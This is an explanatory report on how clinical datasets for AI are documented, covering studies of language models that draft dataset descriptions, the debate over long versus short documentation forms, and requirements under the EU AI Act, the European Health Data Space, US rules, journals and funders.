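The survey is also a weak basis for deciding what to leave out. Three of the 23 participants had never heard of the basic concepts of data management and left before rating anything, so at most 20 people supplied the ratings. With about ten people in a group, one vote can decide whether a field counts as relevant. In a group of ten, five "essential" votes are enough if everyone else chooses "less essential", but a single "non-essential" vote raises the number needed to seven.

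All the participants worked in one cancer network, so they may have had little reason to think about other sources of data, such as family doctors' records. The 29 fields that neither group considered relevant included the distribution of sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity. A hospital choosing a model for a mixed population would probably consider that field relevant. Bottomly's team acknowledges that other people may need the rejected fields, and describes the study as a first step towards larger ones. The team did not test whether curators complete the new form more often, or whether consumers make better decisions with it.

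### What software can write

Software can count the blanks in a column but can't explain them. The table shows how the work would divide for Marle Valley.

| Subject | What software can calculate | What a person has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 81% of C-reactive protein results are blank | Doctors order the test mainly when they suspect an infection |
| Groups | 4.5% of patients need an interpreter | Reception staff sometimes entered ethnicity without asking |
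| Changes | Recorded ulcers rose by a third in 2019 | The health authority began paying for foot checks |
| Labels | The share of patients with a foot ulcer | Nurses counted only broken skin below the ankle |
| Errors | The number of weights above 150 kg | Some clinics entered weight in pounds |

Some tools combine the two kinds of information. *Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)* (2025) describes a Datasheet extended for medical research with a checklist, a data dictionary (a list of what each column means) and software that checks the data.

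Language models can also draft explanations of a dataset's columns. In *DataAtlas*, Giancotti, Fani and colleagues (2026) built a program that calculates basic facts about each column and passes them, with some sample values, to a language model, which writes a one-sentence description. They tested it on three clinical datasets, covering organ donation, intensive care and surgery.

Another language model compared descriptions written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with the official ones, without being told which was which. It rated GPT-4's better for 47% of the columns in the organ donation data, 60% in the intensive-care data and 95% in the surgery data. Some of the official descriptions were easy to improve on, such as the one for the "ethnicity" column, which was just "ethnicity".

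A human expert also reviewed 21 columns from each dataset and rated most of the descriptions correct. The models made plausible mistakes. They confused admission to hospital with admission to intensive care, got units of temperature wrong, and mixed up oxygen levels from a pulse oximeter with those from arterial blood. The last mistake would hide a distinction that a consumer needs in order to check for errors in patients with darker skin.

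The automated checks were less convincing. One column holds values such as "5257/1/2", meaning patient 5257, first stay, second day. The program described the column as a timestamp, and the paper counts this as a success. The model that audited the official documentation also marked one description as inaccurate, even though that description had won its comparison with the generated one.

The generated descriptions were still useful. When Giancotti's team gave them to a language model that was writing database queries, it answered 88% of 25 clinical questions correctly, up from 52% without them. The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. For sensitive data, the team recommends a model that runs on the hospital's own computers, so that sample values don't go to an outside company, but the only such model they tested generally did worst.

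Even a better language model can't reliably supply facts about a dataset that it was never given. In *Less Is More?*, Gan, Das and colleagues (2026) used four small language models to describe 252 public datasets from London. Given only a title, the models wrote fluent descriptions that could include invented update schedules and warnings about methods. Another language model scored the descriptions for quality. For all four models, the average score was higher with the title alone than when column names and sample rows were added. The scoring model had no way to check the facts and gave higher scores to text that sounded complete. The researchers advise getting provenance from a separate source or asking for it explicitly.

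In documentation for a hospital dataset, an invented explanation could be worse than a blank. If model-generated documentation said that C-reactive protein results were missing "because of incomplete record keeping", a consumer might fill the gaps with average values. If the field were empty, the consumer would at least have a reason to ask why the results were missing.

Language models write better documentation when they have a source to read, but they still leave out a good deal. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models research papers and asked them to describe the models or datasets in them. The best filled in 79% of the expected fields for models and 70% for datasets. On average, the ten filled in less than half of the fields on subjects such as ethics and maintenance, which papers seldom discuss. Language models also produced the expected answers, although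 people checked a sample, so the scores partly measure agreement between language models.

Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that 54% of generated descriptions of AI models were entirely correct, and that sections requiring interpretation matched the reference text less closely than factual ones. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024), which studied 4,041 papers describing datasets, cites preliminary accuracy figures for the extraction method it used: 88% for a dataset's uses, 81% for its annotation and 70% for how it was collected. None of these three studies focused on hospital records.

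People make mistakes too. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) tested language models on descriptions of laboratory experiments. In some cases where a model disagreed with the existing label, a senior curator sided with the model. Software may therefore help curators find doubtful entries as well as write first drafts.

Bridge2AI's *D4D Examples* offers datasheets for AI-READI and other projects in the programme. AI drafted them from existing material, and people then checked them. This could take much less time than the original Healthsheet did, but someone who knows how the data were produced still has to check the drafts.

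### Long forms and short ones

There is a reasonable case against long forms, no matter how much of the text is written by software. A busy curator facing 83 questions may write "not applicable" until the form is full. An editor then sees a complete document in which the one sentence that matters is hard to find.

There is some indirect evidence that counting completed fields is a poor way to judge documentation. The converted LIDC-IDRI scans passed every automated check even though the people who made the labels were not named. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, two of the models each filled in about 56% of the fields for datasets, but one scored 4.1 out of 5 for quality and the other 3.4. This evidence is indirect because it comes from machines rather than tired curators.

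Supporters of short forms reply that a few well-chosen disclosures provide most of the value. The closest thing to evidence for this is the 12 fields that both of Bottomly's groups found relevant and clear, but those ratings don't show whether a field would have prevented a mistake. A note about the new record software would have helped someone using MIMIC-III more than dozens of other answers, and a general list of essential fields might not have included it.

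Long forms can also prompt curators to look for problems they hadn't noticed, as the BookCorpus Datasheet did. That benefit disappears if curators, or a language model, fill in the answers without checking the data. None of the studies here compared long and short forms by how many curators finished them, how accurate the answers were or how consumers used them.

Until someone does, the sensible compromise is a short compulsory part and a longer optional one. The compulsory part should cover what neither software nor a consumer can recover from the file: who could get into the dataset, why values are missing, how people or programs assigned the labels, what changed over the years, and whom to contact with questions. It should also include an open question, such as "What mistake would a newcomer make with these data?" Marle Valley's data manager could probably answer that in five minutes,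 starting with the weights in pounds.

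## Who can require documentation

Even a short compulsory form needs someone who can enforce it. Regulators can block a product or impose a fine, funders can refuse a grant, and journals and repositories can reject a paper or a dataset. The table shows the main official rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who can read the result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Companies that develop high-risk AI systems | Regulators and the bodies that assess products | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
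| European Health Data Space, dataset description | Hospitals and other holders of health data | Anyone | From 26 March 2029 for most data |
| European Health Data Space, quality label | Holders of publicly funded datasets | Consumers see the label, and officials can check the evidence | From 26 March 2029 for most data |
| US device review | Companies that make medical devices | The regulator sees the full file, the public a summary | Already applies |
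| US certification of record software | Developers whose certified software includes predictive tools | Users of the software | Deadline was 31 December 2024; a later proposal would remove the duty |

### The AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, a developer's management of its training, validation and test data has to cover:

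- the data's origin and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection
- labelling, cleaning and other preparation
- assumptions about what the data measure
- biases that could harm people's health or rights, and measures against them
- gaps that prevent the developer from complying with the Act.

The item on assumptions would have applied to the American program that predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it. Its developer would have had to explain what cost was supposed to represent.

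Article 10 mostly governs how developers handle data. The documentation requirements are in a separate list, the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Where relevant, developers must supply "datasheets" describing the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. They must also describe the test data and report accuracy for specific groups of patients. The annex does not prescribe the questions from Gebru and colleagues' Datasheet or any other format.

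Neither text specifically requires developers to explain why values are missing, how often labellers agreed or which devices took the measurements. A developer could report that two radiologists labelled every image without disclosing that they disagreed on a third of them. An assessor could still object, because the data must be as free of errors as possible, but only if they thought to ask about disagreements.

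Hospitals can't read this file. Under Article 13, they get instructions for use, which have to include information about the datasets only "when appropriate".

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 the EU adopted amendments, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems on a separate list, such as software that sets the price of health insurance, come under the rules on 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU attributed the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards that developers need to show compliance.

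Device makers had wanted more than a delay. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, argued in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that companies selling AI for cancer pathology already have to demonstrate clinical validity under device law, so a separate AI procedure would add no meaningful safety check. The European Parliament supported moving the AI requirements into device law, but MedTech Europe later reported that the Council's preference for keeping both sets of rules had prevailed.

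There may be less duplication than the association suggests. The bodies that assess devices point out in Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that a single integrated procedure covers both laws. They worry instead that they may need a new official designation under the AI Act before they can do the work.

The rules for devices could still change. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. According to the Council of the EU, Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. A specialist quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, said the proposal would effectively move the AI Act's requirements into an annex of the device regulations. Developers might then have much the same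 duties under a different law.

### The European Health Data Space

A device developer is usually a dataset consumer and may not know why a hospital's blood results are missing. The European Health Data Space (EHDS), a 2025 regulation on access to health records, imposes duties on the hospital.

The regulation (available on EUR-Lex) requires "health data holders", which include hospitals, disease registries and research institutes, to describe their datasets and check at least once a year that the descriptions are accurate. The descriptions cover the data's source, scope, nature and main characteristics, and the conditions for access. A national health data access body, which decides who may use the data, publishes the descriptions in a public catalogue.

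A holder that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its public hospitals. Individual researchers and microenterprises (roughly, organisations with fewer than ten staff) are exempt unless their country decides otherwise.

Holders must also attach a data quality and utility label to datasets they collected and processed with public funding. The label is optional for other datasets. It covers the available documentation, technical quality, checks for bias, the period and population, delays in supplying the data, and any merging with other datasets.

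In September 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for the descriptions. The recitals in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2098* (2026) name HealthDCAT-AP, a machine-readable format, as the common framework. The European Commission's *HealthDCAT-AP*, a draft specification from May, lists the format's fields. The compulsory fields depend on whether the dataset is public, restricted or non-public. The table compares the EU's requirements with what a consumer needs to know.

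| Subject | AI Act | EHDS description (draft fields) | EHDS label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Origin and provenance | Source and provenance | Source |
| Original purpose | Yes, for personal data | Purpose of processing | Not named |
| People included | Representative enough for the intended use | Population, typical ages, number of people | Population and, where applicable, representativeness |
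| Missing values | Gaps that prevent compliance | No dedicated field | Completeness, but not causes |
| Labels for training | Labelling procedures | No dedicated field | Not named |
| Measuring devices | Not named | No dedicated field | Not named |
| Changes over time | Not named | Differences between versions | Merged or added data |

If the fictional Marle Valley Trust were in the EU, its label might show that 19% of its diabetes patients have a C-reactive protein result, but the trust would not have to explain why the rest have none. It could explain this in the free-text description or link to a longer document, since the draft format has fields for both.

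Most of these duties apply from 26 March 2029. For some categories, including genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts, they apply from 26 March 2031. The Commission must set the label's technical specifications by 26 March 2027, taking Article 10 of the AI Act into account. CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured* describes QUANTUM, an EU project developing the label.

Device developers will therefore have to document the provenance of their data almost eight months before hospitals have to describe theirs. For clinical trial data, the gap is more than two and a half years. Until the hospitals' duties begin, developers will have to get this information through contracts or voluntary cooperation.

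### American regulators

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before companies can sell them. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked companies to describe how they collected their training and test data and kept the two separate, which patients and sites the data came from, and how they determined the correct answers. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it may face questions that delay its product.

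The FDA keeps much of a company's submission confidential, and the public usually gets a summary. The draft guidance includes an example model card that companies could add to the summary. A model card is a short, structured description of a model and its data.

Reviews of the public documents have found that they contain little information about the data. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the authorisations reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% gave no information on age. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on 17 points covering their data, models and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17, and scores had risen by only about 0.9 points since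 guidelines came out in 2021.

These studies can't show what companies told the FDA in confidence. An FDA reviewer may have seen a full breakdown by ethnicity that the public summary omits. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the device has only that summary and whatever else the company agrees to send.

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, requires developers of certified health record software to give some of this information directly to users. Developers don't have to include predictive tools, but if they do, they must give users "source attributes" for them, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these include the tool's funding, its intended use, uses to avoid, and descriptions of the training and test data, all in plain language. The full criterion,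 in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), also covers who was eligible for the training data, how representative those data were, and how relevant they are to the setting where staff will use the tool. It has no separate item on missing values or the accuracy of labels.

Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review. The rule therefore covers products such as Epic's sepsis model. Epic would not have to supply the attributes for a tool that a hospital itself bought from another company and connected.

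The US health department has since proposed to drop much of this. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the proposed rule, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one on decision support. Developers would no longer have to disclose their data sources, according to Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*. The proposal came about a year after the deadline for supplying source attributes, so the department had little time to find out whether clinicians used them before proposing to remove the requirement. Hospitals could still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital has less bargaining power than a federal agency.

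### Journals, funders and repositories

Journals can reject a study before anyone relies on it or retract it later, as some did with papers based on the Kaggle stroke data. Otherwise, they mostly encourage good reporting, for example by asking authors to follow TRIPOD+AI. The European Association of Science Editors suggests that editors could similarly encourage authors to assess how closely their datasets follow the recommendations from Alderman and colleagues and to identify anything missing, though authors would be free to decline.

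Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to make provenance reporting mandatory. This would help only if someone checked the answers. Many imaging competitions still report their labelling instructions poorly, even though the BIAS guidelines cover them. An editor could at least take a few minutes to check that a paper says who collected the data and where, and reject it if its authors don't know.

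In 2025, the machine learning conference NeurIPS set a stricter condition by requiring a Croissant file with each new dataset submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track. It warned that it could reject submissions without one. The rule is easy to enforce because software can check that the file exists and has the right structure, but software can't verify that a named hospital supplied the data.

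Funders can set documentation requirements before the data exist. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing them. The plan covers metadata and other documentation, and following it becomes a condition of the grant. Staff assess the plan before awarding the grant, when there is no documentation to inspect, so later checks matter more. A funder could withhold the final payment until someone outside the team has tried to use the dataset relying only on its documentation.

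In the EU, the EHDS will make the label compulsory for publicly funded datasets and will require EU institutions and other contracting authorities to refer to the label's specifications in the relevant tenders and calls for proposals.

Repositories are well placed to check documentation because they have the dataset. PhysioNet asks curators for sections on methods, data description and usage notes, and an editor reviews each submission. Reviewing every submission is practical for a specialist site but much harder for one as large as Kaggle. Kaggle could still require uploaders of health data to choose between "real patients", "synthetic" and "unknown", and display the answer at the top of the page. Some uploaders would lie, but "unknown" would have been an accurate warning on the stroke file.

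### The case for and against mandates

The main argument for mandates is that the people who can write the documentation rarely suffer when it is missing. A hospital that skips it saves a week of work, while developers elsewhere waste months and patients may get a worse tool. A rule that applies to everyone also protects honest curators from losing users to rivals who disclose nothing.

Documentation requirements for developers can also influence curators who have no legal duty to document their data. A company that must document data provenance for a European device has a reason to avoid datasets of unknown origin, and perhaps to pay more for well-documented ones. An American hospital that wants European companies to use its data would therefore benefit from documenting it well.

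The most common objection is that documentation takes time and money. In CPME's *Feedback on Commission Implementing Regulation laying down the minimum metadata elements* (2026), European doctors' organisations argue that describing datasets takes time from patients during a workforce crisis, partly for the benefit of commercial users. They want software companies to automate the descriptions, access bodies to translate doctors' free text into the required format, and national authorities to pay.

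CPME also asked for a general exemption for individuals and microenterprises, which the EHDS already contains, although countries can override it. The problem is more serious for practices just above the size limit. Suppose a practice has 12 staff who each work 220 days a year. A description that took five days would use about 0.2% of their working time, while a long form that took 40 days would use 1.5%. Five days seems reasonable for giving the public information about the data, but 40 would be hard to justify for a dataset that nobody may ever request.

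The Commission did not accept all of these suggestions. CPME wanted holders to provide descriptions only on request, but the final recitals have no such limit. Countries can let an intermediary take over the duties of some holders, which would suit small practices. The TEHDAS2 project has published a practical guide to writing the descriptions. Holders may recover some of the cost of preparing data through access fees, but only if someone applies to use the data.

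A mandate could do more damage in poorer countries. Alderman and colleagues note that hospitals there may lack the money or infrastructure to curate data at all. If journals and device companies accepted only fully documented datasets, they would exclude many of these hospitals and leave developers with even less data on the patients treated there. Rules should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer and reject only datasets with no identifiable source. Wealthy funders that want data from these hospitals should also pay to document it.

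Another objection is that people will fill in the form without thinking, especially since officials find checklists easier to enforce than reflective statements. The EHDS partly protects against this by requiring holders to give the access body enough evidence to verify a label, and by letting the body revoke a wrong one. However, the body is only required to investigate if it has reason to think a label is inaccurate. Random checks would catch errors that nobody has reported. An inspector could pick one column, ask the hospital why values are missing, and compare the answer with the documentation.

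Finally, curators might respond to a mandate by sharing less. Journals and repositories face this risk because a hospital that dislikes their rules can keep its data to itself. The risk is lower under the EHDS, which also obliges holders to supply data for approved uses, normally within three months of a request. Repositories cannot compel sharing, so they would do better to start with a few compulsory questions and see whether submissions fall before adding more.
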